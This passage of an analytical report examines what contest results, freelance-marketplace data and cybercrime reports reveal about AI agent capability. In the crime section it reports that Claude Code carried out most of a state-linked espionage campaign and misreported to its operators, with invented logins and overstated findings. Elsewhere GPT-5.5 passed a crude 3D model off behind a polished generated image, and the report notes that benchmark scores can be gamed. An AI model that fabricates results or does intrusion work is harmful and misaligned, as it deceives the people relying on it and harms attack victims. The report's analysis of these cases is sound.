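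The researchers also used contest results to rate Agent K against 5,856 human competitors. It placed in the top 38%, behind roughly 2,200 people, and they described this as comparable to an Expert, two ranks below Grandmaster. Yet its rating also fell within the middle half of the human Grandmasters' ratings, so at least a quarter of the Grandmasters rated no higher than it did. This rating is a poor test of whether an agent belongs among the site's best competitors, because it ranks so many of them that low.

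### Why winning came before doing the job

OpenAI's system came second in the world at AtCoder the same year METR found that AI tools slowed experienced developers down. A large part of the explanation is that contests check solutions instantly and for free. NVIDIA collected 22,000 old problems with automatic tests and trained its models on solutions to them. During the IOI, it could generate 1,800 programs for a problem because discarding a bad one took almost no effort.

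Few workplaces have such a judge. If the bank's programmer had to check 50 proposed repairs at 20 minutes each, she would spend nearly 17 hours to save two hours of work. An agent that needs 50 submissions can therefore win a contest and still be useless to the bank. Better automatic tests would leave the programmer less to check, which is one reason to expect agents to take over well-tested software sooner than poorly tested software.

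Contest organisers also do much of a data scientist's job before the contest starts. DrivenData and its partners chose the problems, gathered the data, decided how to measure success and wrote the instructions. OpenAI accepts that MLE-bench has the same limitation, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own AI engineering benchmark gives o1-preview top marks*. In a real project, someone may spend weeks finding out that the data is wrong or that the client needs a different prediction.

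Contestants usually don't have to maintain their programs after the contest or explain them to colleagues. Winning Kaggle entries can be especially hard to use afterwards. NVIDIA's winning entry used 150 models, and a company might accept slightly worse predictions to run only one.

Contest wins are still useful as advance notice. They show that a model can solve a difficult problem when the problem is clear and the budget is large. Customers can get a similar model very soon afterward, as they did with the AtCoder system and GPT-5.6, but they have to supply the clear problem, the tests and the money themselves.

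### Ratings when people secretly use AI

Rating systems credit the account holder with the work. This is fairly reliable in supervised finals, but organizers of online contests can't watch every entrant, so covert AI use is hard to count. Darragh and Lukyanenko disclosed how they worked, but an entrant who used AI without saying so would look the same on the leaderboard as someone who wrote every line by hand.

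The effect is easiest to see with Elo ratings, a system from chess. A player with rating *A* should beat one with rating *B* with this probability:

1 / (1 + 10^((*B* − *A*) / 400))

An agent rated 2,000 should beat a person rated 1,600 about 91% of the time. Suppose all the people secretly start using AI that makes them 400 points stronger. Their ratings barely change, because they mostly play one another and have all improved equally. The agent now wins only half its games against them, so its rating falls towards 1,600 even though its ability hasn't changed.

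If only some people secretly use AI, the ratings of honest competitors fall as well. A claim such as "better than 90% of human programmers" then compares an agent with a mixture of people and agents in unknown proportions. Secret use also hides what agents can do, because the good results they produce are counted as human achievements. Both errors make agents look weaker relative to people than they are.

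One remedy is to enter the same agent every year, with its model, harness and budget unchanged. If it beats 90% of entrants one year and 70% the next, the field has probably become stronger or the problems have changed. A new agent that beats 90% in the second year is therefore better than the old one, even though its percentile matches the old agent's first result. This only works if the developer keeps the old model available.

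### Rating

Live finals are better than benchmarks for showing that an agent can do something at all, because the problems are new and officials usually check the result. They are worse for estimating how often an ordinary user would succeed. Repeated runs on a fixed set of past contests are more useful for comparing agents than a single live rank, as long as every agent has the same budget and no access to leaked answers.

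| Field | Exact algorithm contest | Heuristic contest | Live Kaggle rank | Score on past Kaggle contests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the signal tracks | Upper-bound capability | Upper-bound capability | Deployed capability of agents and the people directing them | Capability on well-defined tasks within a set budget |
| Direction of bias | Level too high as a guide to ordinary programming; trend too flat once systems solve everything | Level too high, because budgets are large and scoring is automatic; trend unclear, because problems and budgets change | Level too high as a guide to agents working alone; trend too flat as more human entrants use AI | Level too high when answers leak; trend too steep when developers tune agents to the same contests |
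| Delay | Days to weeks | Days to weeks | Weeks to months | Weeks to months |
| Ease of gaming | Hard in a supervised final; easier in a private run, because the company can hide a failure | Hard when final tests use new inputs | Moderately cheap: enter many contests and advertise the best rank | Cheap: choose favourable contests or use leaked answers |

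## Reading freelance marketplace data

Clients on freelance marketplaces pay with their own money and decide whether the work is good enough, so these marketplaces provide the human judgment that programming contests lack. On Upwork, one of the largest, a client posts a job, freelancers send proposals, and the client hires one for a fixed price or by the hour.

"Freelance data" can mean two different things. Marketplace transaction records cover what clients posted, whom they hired and what they paid. They describe human freelancers, so you have to infer any effect of AI. Job-based tests give agents projects that freelancers have already finished, and somebody grades the results. These benchmarks measure agents directly. News stories often cite a fall in writing jobs and an agent's test score as if they were evidence of the same thing.

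### Comparing exposed work with unexposed work

A fall in translation jobs after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 could mean that AI replaced translators, or that clients were cutting back on all freelance work. Researchers separate these explanations with a method called difference in differences, which compares the change in work that AI can do with the change over the same period in work that it can't.

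In this invented example, the numbers are monthly contracts.

| Category | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 1,000 | 720 | −28% |
| Music production | 500 | 400 | −20% |

If translation had followed music production, it would have fallen to 800 contracts. The actual figure is 10% below that, so the estimated effect of AI is a 10% loss, not 28%:

effect = (720 / 1,000) ÷ (400 / 500) − 1 = −10%

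This comparison assumes that the two categories would have moved in parallel without AI. Researchers can check whether the categories moved in parallel before the release, but not whether they would have continued to. The estimate will also be wrong if AI affects the comparison category. For example, clients who save money on translation might spend it on music, which would widen the gap and exaggerate the loss in translation work.

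### What the studies found

Studies from before 2025 are now mostly of historical interest because they measured the effects of early chatbots and image generators. A 2024 study by Hui and colleagues, later described for Brookings, found that freelancers in occupations exposed to AI lost work and earnings, and that top freelancers were affected more. A study of job postings by Zhu and colleagues found more competition for the remaining work. According to The Decoder, applications per posting rose by 8.57% for jobs that were easy to automate.

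The most useful recent study is *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026), which followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers through 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. Each freelancer got an exposure score, defined as the share of tasks in their line of work for which a language model could at least halve the time needed without lowering quality. Photography scored 0.02, accounting 0.20 and legal translation 0.80.

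After ChatGPT's release, contracts in the most exposed category fell by about 7.0% relative to an unexposed one. In the year to March 2026, the gap was 9.6%. In exposed categories, price also became a better predictor of who got work, while a freelancer's skills, education and reputation became weaker predictors. Siddiq and Zhang think clients may have concluded that AI makes one freelancer's work much like another's.

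Over half of the quarterly records showed no contracts, so the researchers analysed the logarithm of one plus the number of contracts. The percentages therefore describe changes in "one plus contracts", and a 7% fall means a 14% loss of contracts for a freelancer who had one a quarter.

The sample is also limited to people who had a contract in 2022 and still had a visible profile in March 2026. It leaves out translators who gave up and closed their accounts, which probably makes the loss look too small. But it also leaves out everyone who joined after 2022, so work that moved from established translators to newcomers would look like lost demand. It isn't clear which error is larger.

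### Upwork's figures for 2026

Company results and job-posting counts come out much sooner than studies, but they usually lack a comparison group. In the second quarter of 2026, $966.4 million worth of work passed through Upwork, 3.6% less than a year earlier, according to PYMNTS's *Upwork Navigates Cross-Currents as AI Reshapes Freelance Demand*. Upwork had identified about 10% of its volume as especially exposed to automation, and chief executive Hayden Brown said this part was shrinking faster than the company had expected.

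The number of active clients fell by 4%, to 763,000. It had fallen by 7% in the year to September 2025, according to figures Upwork gave investors. Client losses slowed while automation, by Brown's account, sped up, so the client count is a poor gauge of automation.

Postings fell much more than spending. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) cites the data company Vollna's count of more than 2.2 million Upwork postings from 2025. Writing jobs fell by 32%, translation by 20%, and IT and networking by 27%. Eleven of the 12 main categories shrank. Translation is the most exposed work in Siddiq and Zhang's data, yet it fell less than IT, so a general decline on the platform probably explains much of these losses. The 32% drop alone therefore doesn't measure AI's effect on writing, which requires a comparison group.

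In the first half of 2026, entry-level postings fell by 29.3% and the whole market by 19.1%. By the same calculation as before, entry-level postings fell by about 13% relative to the whole market.

A $50 job and a $5,000 job each count as one posting, so losing small jobs reduces the number of postings far more than the money spent. Upwork's managers said in early 2026 that AI was reducing business from contracts of $500 or less. GigRadar (2026), whose customers bid for Upwork jobs, tested this explanation for the company's slowdown against 448,118 postings. It agreed that Upwork was shrinking, but found the decline in a different part of the marketplace than Upwork had claimed.

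Business spending records could help show what replaced the lost freelance jobs. A company-card provider such as Ramp can see whether a business that stopped paying freelancers began paying an AI company. But a subscription payment would not show whether an agent did the work or an employee did it with help from a chatbot.

### Why a lost writing job is weak evidence about agents

Suppose a shop owner used to pay a freelancer on Upwork $60 to write product descriptions. Now the owner tells a chatbot what to write, checks the draft, corrects the mistakes and publishes it. The owner may accept worse text because it is almost free. The job disappears from Upwork even though no agent has completed the project on its own.

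The evidence fits this explanation well. In the postings study that The Decoder covered, job losses were greatest in fields where people searched most for tools such as ChatGPT. They also began soon after ChatGPT came out, when it could draft text but not finish a project. Even Siddiq and Zhang's exposure score measures whether a language model could save a worker time, which is much easier than doing the job alone.

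Agents may be part of the reason the gap has been larger since spring 2025. But better chatbots and more people using them would have the same effect, and contract counts can't distinguish between these three causes.

Steady postings can also lead readers to underestimate agents. If freelancers keep taking jobs but give the work to agents, agents could become far more capable without any fall in postings.

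### Hidden AI use and a changing mix of jobs

Huxiu reports that 76% of freelancers on Fiverr, another large marketplace, use AI tools. When a freelancer has an agent do a whole job and sends the client the result, the marketplace records a sale by a person. Transaction data therefore show almost no work by agents, however much agents do.

Averages can also move because the mix of jobs changes. Upwork's *AI Trends on the World's Work Marketplace* reports that freelancers who do AI-related work earn over 40% more per hour. *Work at the Frontier*, a joint study by Upwork and OpenAI published in November 2026, compared postings in the same subcategory and month. Those related to AI offered hourly rates only 1.5% higher, according to Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026). The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first measures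 what freelancers received and the second what clients offered. Still, most of the premium probably comes from AI work being concentrated in fields that already paid well.

The joint study also found that fixed budgets for AI-related projects were about 52% higher, and that hourly contracts involved about 41% more hours in their first 90 days. So the projects were bigger, but they paid about the same per hour.

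Spending per client on Upwork rose 5% to a record $5,230, according to PYMNTS. That average rises when small clients leave, even if the remaining clients spend no more. It also seems to cover a whole year, since second-quarter volume was only about $1,270 per client. If so, it includes months before the latest decline.

Listings for cleaning up AI output rose by 87%, according to a Guardian report described in *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says* (Southern, 2026). This is evidence that people use AI a lot and that some of the output needs repair, but it doesn't show that AI's work is getting worse.

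### Who publishes the figures

Upwork makes money when clients hire people, and it also sells AI services, so it benefits when people believe that AI makes skilled freelancers more valuable. It has called the replacement of freelancers by AI "real, but limited and transitional". OpenAI, which published the joint study with Upwork, also gains if AI and freelancers appear to complement each other. Since April 2026, users have been able to search for Upwork freelancers in ChatGPT, as The AI Economy's *You Can Now Use Upwork in ChatGPT to Find Freelancers* (2026) describes.

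Freelance marketplaces' figures can be correct and still give a partial picture. Upwork data from 2025 showed that freelancers who did a substantial amount of coding earned 11% more for the same jobs than in November 2022, according to Axios' *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study* (2025). But a pay figure covers only people whom clients still hire. In July 2026, while its own client count was falling, Upwork (2026) announced that the share of skilled American knowledge workers who freelance had risen from 28% to 38% in a year, a finding based partly on a survey of 2,400 people.

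Brown's admission that exposed work was disappearing faster than expected deserves more weight than either of these, because it was bad news for the company.

### The Remote Labor Index

The most informative job-based test is the Remote Labor Index, a joint project of the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (*Remote Labor Index*, 2025) advertised on Upwork and paid freelancers an average of $41 for samples of past work. They recruited 358 freelancers, collected 550 projects and kept 240 after checking and filtering, including a few dozen from elsewhere online.

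Each project consists of the client's brief, any files needed and the work the professional delivered. One client asked for a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, and another asked for a 60-second cartoon advertisement for a tree-care company. Half the projects took a person more than 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200.

Three judges independently compare the agent's work with the professional's. Each has up to 20 minutes to decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good, and the majority vote determines whether the agent succeeds. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent succeeds.

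The judges agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that their judgments were reliable, because nearly every project failed. Two judges who each approved a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time. The researchers partly addressed this by rechecking every success.

At launch in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on six of 240 projects (2.5%). Those six were cheaper than average, worth $1,720 in total, or 1.2% of the value of the whole set. In a sample of about 400 evaluations, judges found poor quality in 45.6% of deliverables, missing parts in 35.7%, and corrupt or unusable files in 17.6%. Some agents sent videos that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. Agents did better at editing audio, designing logos, writing reports and coding interactive charts.

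The choice of projects affects the score in both directions. The projects exclude work that involves talking to clients or working in a team, which probably raises the score because agents would find that work hard. They also exclude back-end software, the part of a program that users don't see, because judges couldn't easily inspect it. That probably lowers the score, since agents are relatively good at programming. The freelancers also chose which samples to sell, so they may have offered better work than a typical client receives.

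### From 2.5% to 15.8%

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 15.8% in July 2026. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. Some reports give 16.1% for Fable 5 because US export controls interrupted the evaluation after 218 projects, according to iFeng's *AI打工大排行* (2026). Stronger models have come out since July, so current agents would probably score higher.

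Better models explain only part of the sixfold rise, because the test setup also changed. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the original spending limit was $30 per project. The new runs allowed $50, or $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. They also gave agents up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and, where needed, a powerful graphics chip. A second agent inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 used the same harness, so the gap between them is better evidence of model progress than the sixfold rise, although their budgets differed.

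Success at this level may not save money. If every attempt had used the full $150, each accepted project would have cost about $950, while the average project had cost a client $633. The actual cost was lower because most attempts stayed under the limit. But someone would still have to review six results to find the good one, and the index's judges needed an average of 11 minutes per result.

With 38 successes in 240 projects, chance alone could move Fable 5's score by about five percentage points either way, which is far too little to explain the rise from 2.5%. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 differ by only five projects, which could easily be luck.

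The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing its human judges with an AI. It adjusted the AI judge to match human decisions on older models, then used it on newer ones. The AI judge gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, nearly three times the human figure. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom that didn't match its crude 3D model, and a judge would have to open the 3D model to notice. The AI judge still ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, so a test that relies on an AI judge may be fine for comparing agents. The success rate it reports could be far too high.

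Longer projects were no harder for agents than shorter ones. Forecasters often describe progress with a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that a model completes 50% of the time. Difficulty didn't rise with length here, so that summary doesn't work for this mix of projects, though it does for coding. Current models can make some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, yet they fail to transcribe music that a skilled professional could write down quickly.

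Even a perfect score on this index would leave much of a freelancer's job untested. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, argue that high scores on this index and two similar tests would not mean that AI can automate whole professions, because the tasks are too self-contained. The client in each task has already worked out what they want and written it down.

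### Why other job-based tests give different success rates

OpenAI's SWE-Lancer consists entirely of software jobs that clients had paid freelancers to do. *UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025), developed at Upwork, covers 322 jobs in eight categories, including writing, translation and data entry. Its designers chose simple, well-defined jobs with a fixed price and a single payment. Neither test includes much of the video, animation and 3D design work that makes the Remote Labor Index so difficult, so agents are likely to score higher on both.

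The grading also differs. For each UpBench job, expert freelancers turn the client's post into five to 20 criteria, and human graders mark each one as passed or failed. Mazeika and colleagues found in early trials that work could satisfy such a checklist and still fall short of professional standards, so their judges compare whole projects.

A checklist can also produce two very different headline figures for the same agent, the share of requirements it meets and the share of jobs it completes. Suppose each job has ten essential criteria and an agent has a 90% chance of meeting each one. If those chances are independent, the agent will meet all ten, and so complete the job, only 35% of the time (0.9^10).

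The size of the task also matters. Mazeika and colleagues note that models were already close to human quality on GDPval, an OpenAI test of specific tasks from many professions, when the best agent completed 2.5% of their projects. An agent can write a good market summary for a consultant but be unable to deliver everything the client ordered.

The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), summarising Upwork's research, writes that advanced agents complete only a limited share of simple tasks, but do significantly better when people step in, and better still when people step in several times. Upwork sells human labour, so this finding suits its business, though the bank's programmer would also expect it. A score for an agent working alone can therefore understate what a freelancer and an agent achieve together.

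### Agents that work under their own accounts

The $1,720 in "dollars earned" that the index lists for Manus is what professionals had charged for the same projects. No client paid Manus, and it never had to win a job or answer a client's questions, as an agent selling work under its own account would have to.

Anyone who claims an agent has done freelance work through a marketplace should publish every proposal it sent, along with refunds, disputes and any messages a person wrote. A low hiring rate would be weak evidence that the agent is incapable, because even a capable agent would lose most of its bids. GigRadar found that clients replied to only 5.1% of proposals in the second quarter of 2026.

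Repeat hiring would be better evidence, provided the client knew an agent was doing the work. A client who comes back has seen the results and is willing to pay again, whereas a first sale may only show that the agent wrote a persuasive proposal.

### Rating

Marketplace transactions are worse than benchmarks for measuring agents, because they record people's sales and don't show whether an agent or a client with a chatbot did the work. They are useful for studying economic effects if there is a comparison group. The Remote Labor Index is a better guide than most benchmarks to whether an agent can deliver a finished project alone, but it doesn't show what an agent can do with occasional help.

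| Field | Marketplace transactions | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| What the signal tracks | Economic effect and adoption, largely of chatbots | Capability on self-contained projects, with a generous budget and no human help |
| Direction of bias | Level unusable as a success rate; trend too steep when the platform is shrinking for other reasons, too flat when freelancers quietly use agents | Level too low for simple text and software jobs, too high for work that involves talking to clients; trend too steep when budgets and harnesses grow along with the models |
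| Delay | Weeks for postings, months for careful studies | Weeks to months, because people judge every project |
| Ease of gaming | Cheap: choose a flattering average or leave out the comparison group | Hard: 230 of the 240 projects are secret and people do the judging, though a larger budget can raise the score |

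## Reading fraud and cybercrime reports

Attribution is harder for crime reports than for any other family of field signals, because criminals try to hide the work itself, while a freelancer may just not mention that an agent did it. One advantage of crime reports is that criminals risk their own money and freedom, so they have little reason to keep using a tool that doesn't help them.

### Generated content and agent-run crime

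News reports use "AI-enabled crime" for two very different things. In the first, criminals use AI to make text, a voice or a video, and do the rest themselves. In a "distress scam", for example, a person picks the victim, calls to ask for money using an AI imitation of a relative's voice, and collects the payment. In the second, agent-run crime, an AI agent carries out much of the crime, such as a break-in to a company's network.

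One way to distinguish crimes carried out by AI agents from crimes that only use AI as a tool is to ask whether the crime would continue if the criminal walked away after the first instruction. It would if an agent were carrying it out, but not if the criminal were only using a cloned voice.

Some cases are hard to classify because a victim's complaint will rarely show whether the AI was a writing tool or an agent. For example, the FBI describes investment scammers who use AI to produce thousands of conversations, each of which looks different to the victim. The AI is a writing tool if a person reads the replies and decides what to send, but an agent if software does that for weeks and steers each victim towards a payment.

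A reported crime is direct evidence about agents only if an agent carried it out. A rise in fraud using fake voices shows only that speech software is good and that criminals have adopted it.

### How each source learns that AI was involved

- Crime complaints: victims tell the police what happened to them, so they can mention AI only if they noticed it or guessed.
- Breach notifications: companies tell a regulator that an intruder got at personal data. They may know what the intruder took without knowing whether a person, an agent or an older program did it.
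- Agency warnings: security agencies combine victims' reports with their own investigations. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also draws on classified intelligence and industry knowledge, as the NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* explains. Agencies see many cases but publish few details.
- AI companies' threat reports: a company can see what a criminal asked its model to do and how the model responded. This is the best evidence that AI was involved, but the company sees only its own models and may not know what happened to the victims.

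### The FBI's AI figures for 2025

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received 1,008,597 complaints from the public in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion, 26% more than the year before, according to its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). It labelled 22,364 of the complaints (2.2%) "AI related", and these accounted for $893 million of the losses (4.3%).

The label means only that the complaint "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". It would cover someone who lost money to a fake fund that promised profits from an AI trading program, even if a person wrote every message, but not someone who fell for an AI-written email that seemed human. FBI analysts review some complaints and may correct a few of these errors.

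The figure is probably too low overall, because victims have few ways of spotting AI. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026), a trade report on the figures, describes an FBI operation that contacted 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud. 78% did not know they were being scammed, so they could hardly have reported that AI was involved. But SecureWorld overstates the evidence when it calls the AI component of some losses "confirmed", because the FBI's definition doesn't require confirmation.

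The FBI also reads too much into one comparison. Complaints that mentioned AI accounted for $632 million of the $8.65 billion lost to investment fraud, or 7.3%. The FBI says this shows that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. That may well be true, but the share would also be low if most of these scams involved no AI. Criminal groups in Southeast Asia run much of the cryptocurrency fraud with the forced labour of trafficking victims, according to the FBI, and they have less reason to automate because they don't pay these workers.

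The breakdown by type of crime shows where victims mention AI.

| Type of crime | All complaints | Complaints that mention AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 4,356 | 6.0% |
| Employment fraud | 24,688 | 691 | 2.8% |
| Confidence and romance scams | 23,159 | 626 | 2.7% |
| Extortion | 89,129 | 1,764 | 2.0% |
| Business email compromise (fake payment requests) | 24,768 | 135 | 0.5% |
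| Data breach, malware, ransomware, SIM swap and botnet | 10,153 | 144 | 1.4% |

The last row combines the five types that the FBI groups as cyber threats, and it is where agent-run break-ins would mostly appear. Its 144 complaints are very weak evidence of how common such break-ins are. A company hit by ransomware, software that blocks access to files until the victim pays, sees the damage but not who or what caused it.

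The breakdown is also incomplete. The FBI gives each complaint one type, so the counts by type should total 22,364, but they total only 13,496. The missing 40% of complaints could change any row of the table.

Average losses can also exaggerate the effect of AI. The average loss was about $39,900 in complaints that mentioned AI and $20,700 in complaints overall, a difference of 93%. Much of that difference comes from investment fraud, where losses are largest and which makes up a much bigger share of the AI group. Within investment fraud, the averages were about $145,000 with a mention of AI and $118,500 overall, a difference of 22%. Some of the remaining difference may exist because people who lost more described the scam in more detail, and so were more likely to mention AI.

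These figures cannot show a trend, because the FBI did not use the AI label before 2025. The number for 2026 will probably be higher, but part of any rise will come from victims who have learned to mention AI.

### Japan's 830 reports in 16 days

Breach notifications are firmer evidence than complaints because the law requires companies to file them. Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission requires a report within three to five days of discovery. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) covers the commission's first release of preliminary figures. The commission received 830 reports of unauthorised access between 1 and 16 October 2026, compared with fewer than 200 a month from April to June.

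The size of the increase depends on the baseline. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) adds a September figure of 303 reports, a more recent baseline than the spring. The October rate was about 52 reports a day.

| Earlier period | Reports in that period | Reports a day | October rate compared with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2025 | 1,256 | 3.4 | 15 times |
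| April to June 2026 | Fewer than 200 a month | Under 6.6 | At least 8 times |
| September 2026 | 303 | 10.1 | 5 times |

All three comparisons are correct. Reports had been increasing since July, so a writer who wants to isolate what changed in October should compare it with September.

The commission did not say what share of the breaches involved AI, though Nippon.com's staff write that many "are thought" to have done so. If reports would have stayed at September's rate without AI, there would have been about 162 in 16 days, and AI would account for the other 668, or 80% of the total. This estimate could be too high, because it attributes to AI the effects of everything else that changed in October. It could also be too low, because some of September's attackers may have used AI too.

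Alternatively, many of the reports may have come from the same attack. When an intruder breaks into a cloud provider, every customer whose data the provider held may have to notify the commission. *Double Trouble* describes such incidents as increasingly common, and by 6 December Nippon.com had run the headline *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026).

Suppose, for example, that 500 of the 830 reports came from attacks on ten shared providers. Those ten attacks and the other 330 would make 340 separate attacks, or about 21 a day. That would be roughly twice September's rate if every September report was a separate attack.

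Even proof that AI was involved would not show that agents were. News On Japan's *AI Breaks Japan's Language Barrier, Fueling Rise in Cyberattacks* attributes the wave of cyberattacks to AI's command of Japanese, a language that used to be an obstacle for foreign criminals. If so, AI may only be helping people write better messages.

The most widely quoted figure, 260 million people affected since April, is the least useful for judging capability. Xinhua notes that it counts many people more than once. It also depends heavily on six breaches, four of them in October, that each exposed the data of more than 10 million people. An agent that enters one badly protected database can affect more people than an agent that gets past the defences of a hundred small firms. The figures leave out financial and telecommunications companies, so they understate the total harm.

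The commission could learn much more by having investigators look for evidence of agents in a random sample of the October reports. Counting the unclear cases first as "no agent" and then as "agent" would give a range for the share of reports that involved agents. A similar sample from the spring would help show whether that share had risen. Investigators should also group reports that came from the same attack.

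### What the British and American agencies saw

Evidence from other countries makes it more likely that agents caused part of Japan's increase. On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. Martin (2026) summarises the agency's findings in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*. Organisations in several sectors had reported attacks by people using agents. These agents worked faster and searched more exhaustively than human attackers without such tools, and they cost little to run at scale.

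The NCSC also stressed that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness and that their tools gave them nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get. Ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of what the agency saw.

These incidents are useful evidence about deployed capability, even without a success rate. They show that agents can do work that used to need a reasonably competent attacker, at least against organisations with poor defences. They don't show whether agents can break into well-defended ones. Lower cost still matters a great deal, because criminals may spend a few dollars of computing on an attack that wasn't worth an afternoon of their own time.

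On 13 November, the FBI issued an alert about an openly published tool designed for testing defences. According to JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), criminals had misused it since at least August, and some intrusions went from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours. The tool let people with minimal expertise attack several targets at once. In one case, attackers used it to try to sign in to more than 2,250 customer accounts at a backup service, but that figure doesn't show how many attempts succeeded.

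Researchers had found over 1,600 installations of the tool visible on the internet by early November. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Hacker News, gives a count of 8,427 for June to late November. The later count covers a longer period, so the gap does not mean that use grew fivefold in a few weeks. Both counts measure adoption, and some of the installations belong to researchers and companies testing their own systems. About 90% of the installations in the larger count first appeared after the tool was removed from its original website in October, so the removal didn't stop it from spreading.

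On 5 December the FBI widened its warning to a whole class of such tools. Its *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) describes "largely automated" attacks on critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement since at least October. The FBI infers the use of agents from the intruder's speed and behaviour and from traces of known tools. This method can produce false positives, because older automated programs are also fast and attackers can fake the traces. It can also miss agents if attackers remove the traces.

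*FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) explains that an executive order from President Trump directs the FBI to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The phrase in the title is therefore not a claim about capability. Anyone who tracks FBI warnings by searching for "AI" should add the new term, or the count may fall only because the wording changed.

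The FBI did not name any victims or say how many incidents there were. According to Skinner, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said only that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. ThreatRoundup says that people still pick the targets and supervise the agents.

The British and American warnings and the Japanese figures are not fully independent, because agencies share information and some of the attackers use the same tool. Still, the timing in all three countries is close enough that AI agents probably caused a substantial part of Japan's October rise, though there is no good basis for estimating the percentage.

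### Anthropic's espionage case

AI companies can give more detail about what the model did. In November 2025 Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, about a group that it judged to be working for the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them.

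Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. People chose the targets, built the harness that directed the model, and stepped in at perhaps four to six important decision points in each campaign.

The percentage of an attack's steps that an agent performs doesn't measure how much of the skill it supplies. Suppose a campaign has 1,000 steps and the agent performs 850 of them. If the other 150 include designing the harness and deciding which results to trust, the attack may still depend on experts. To show that the agent could replace those experts, someone would have to observe what a beginner achieved with the same system.

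The success rate seems to have been modest, at 7% to 17% if "a small number" of the 30 targets means two to five. But the targets were probably difficult, and Anthropic did not report what the same group achieved without AI.

Claude also often overstated its findings to its operators and sometimes made them up. For instance, it reported obtaining logins that did not work and presented public information as a discovery. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, because people had to check the results. The curl maintainers had the same problem with invented vulnerabilities, but here the extra work fell on the attackers.

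Security researchers criticised Anthropic for leaving out technical evidence. The company named no victims and published none of the traces that defenders use to check whether the same group has attacked them. Some critics doubted that Claude had done much that older automated tools could not. The announcement also first described thousands of requests per second, which Anthropic had to correct to thousands in total, often several per second.

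Outsiders couldn't check the 80 to 90% figure because the evidence was withheld. There can be good reasons for that, such as protecting victims or an investigation, but the correction shows why checking matters. British and American agencies have now described largely automated intrusions themselves, in the attacks of autumn 2026, which makes the general account of the 2025 case much easier to believe but doesn't confirm its details.

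The case also gives a rough idea of how quickly such methods spread. When Anthropic detected the campaign in September 2025, running it took a state-backed group with its own harness. By August 2026, according to the FBI, people with little expertise were misusing a free tool to run complex attacks. One 11-month interval is not enough to establish a general rule, but it supports treating a demonstration that takes substantial resources as an early warning of wider misuse.

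### What Google and OpenAI reported

Google and OpenAI published reports at about the same time as Anthropic, but described less dramatic uses. In October 2025 OpenAI said it had disrupted more than 40 networks of malicious users since February 2024. It found that these users were mostly adding AI to familiar methods to work faster, and that its models had not given them new offensive abilities. It also estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as criminals used it to commit them.

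Google reported in November 2025 that it had found malicious programs that queried a language model while running. One was experimental and could not yet break into a victim's device. Google had seen Russian state hackers use another against Ukraine. Such programs are a step towards agents, but they may still follow a plan that a person wrote.

These accounts are consistent with Anthropic's, because a company that reviews many cases will mostly find ordinary ones, while Anthropic chose to describe its most striking. Together, the accounts suggest that in late 2025 most criminals were using AI as an assistant and a few well-resourced groups had gone much further. The agency warnings show that this has changed in the year since.

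### What the companies can't see, and what they gain

An AI company can no longer monitor criminals once they switch to a model that runs on their own computers. The NCSC links the autumn attacks to cheap open models and to people who illegally resell access to commercial ones. If OpenAI or Anthropic bans fewer criminals next year, the most likely reason may be that criminals have switched to models the company can't monitor.

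The companies also have reasons both to withhold reports of misuse and to publish them. A report can embarrass the company and bring lawsuits and regulation, but it can also advertise a model's power and help sell products that defend against it. Both OpenAI and Anthropic offer security scanners, and both appear in CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*, about an open letter warning that hospitals and companies could soon face AI attacks. The warning was reasonable in light of what followed, but such letters are not independent evidence that the attacks have happened.

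Security agencies don't sell models, although warnings can help them win attention and funding. Their record here is fairly good. In May 2025 the NCSC forecast that AI would almost certainly make parts of cyber intrusion more effective and efficient, and that attacks would become more frequent and intense. More than a year later, it reported a marked rise.

### Why few reports do not prove low capability

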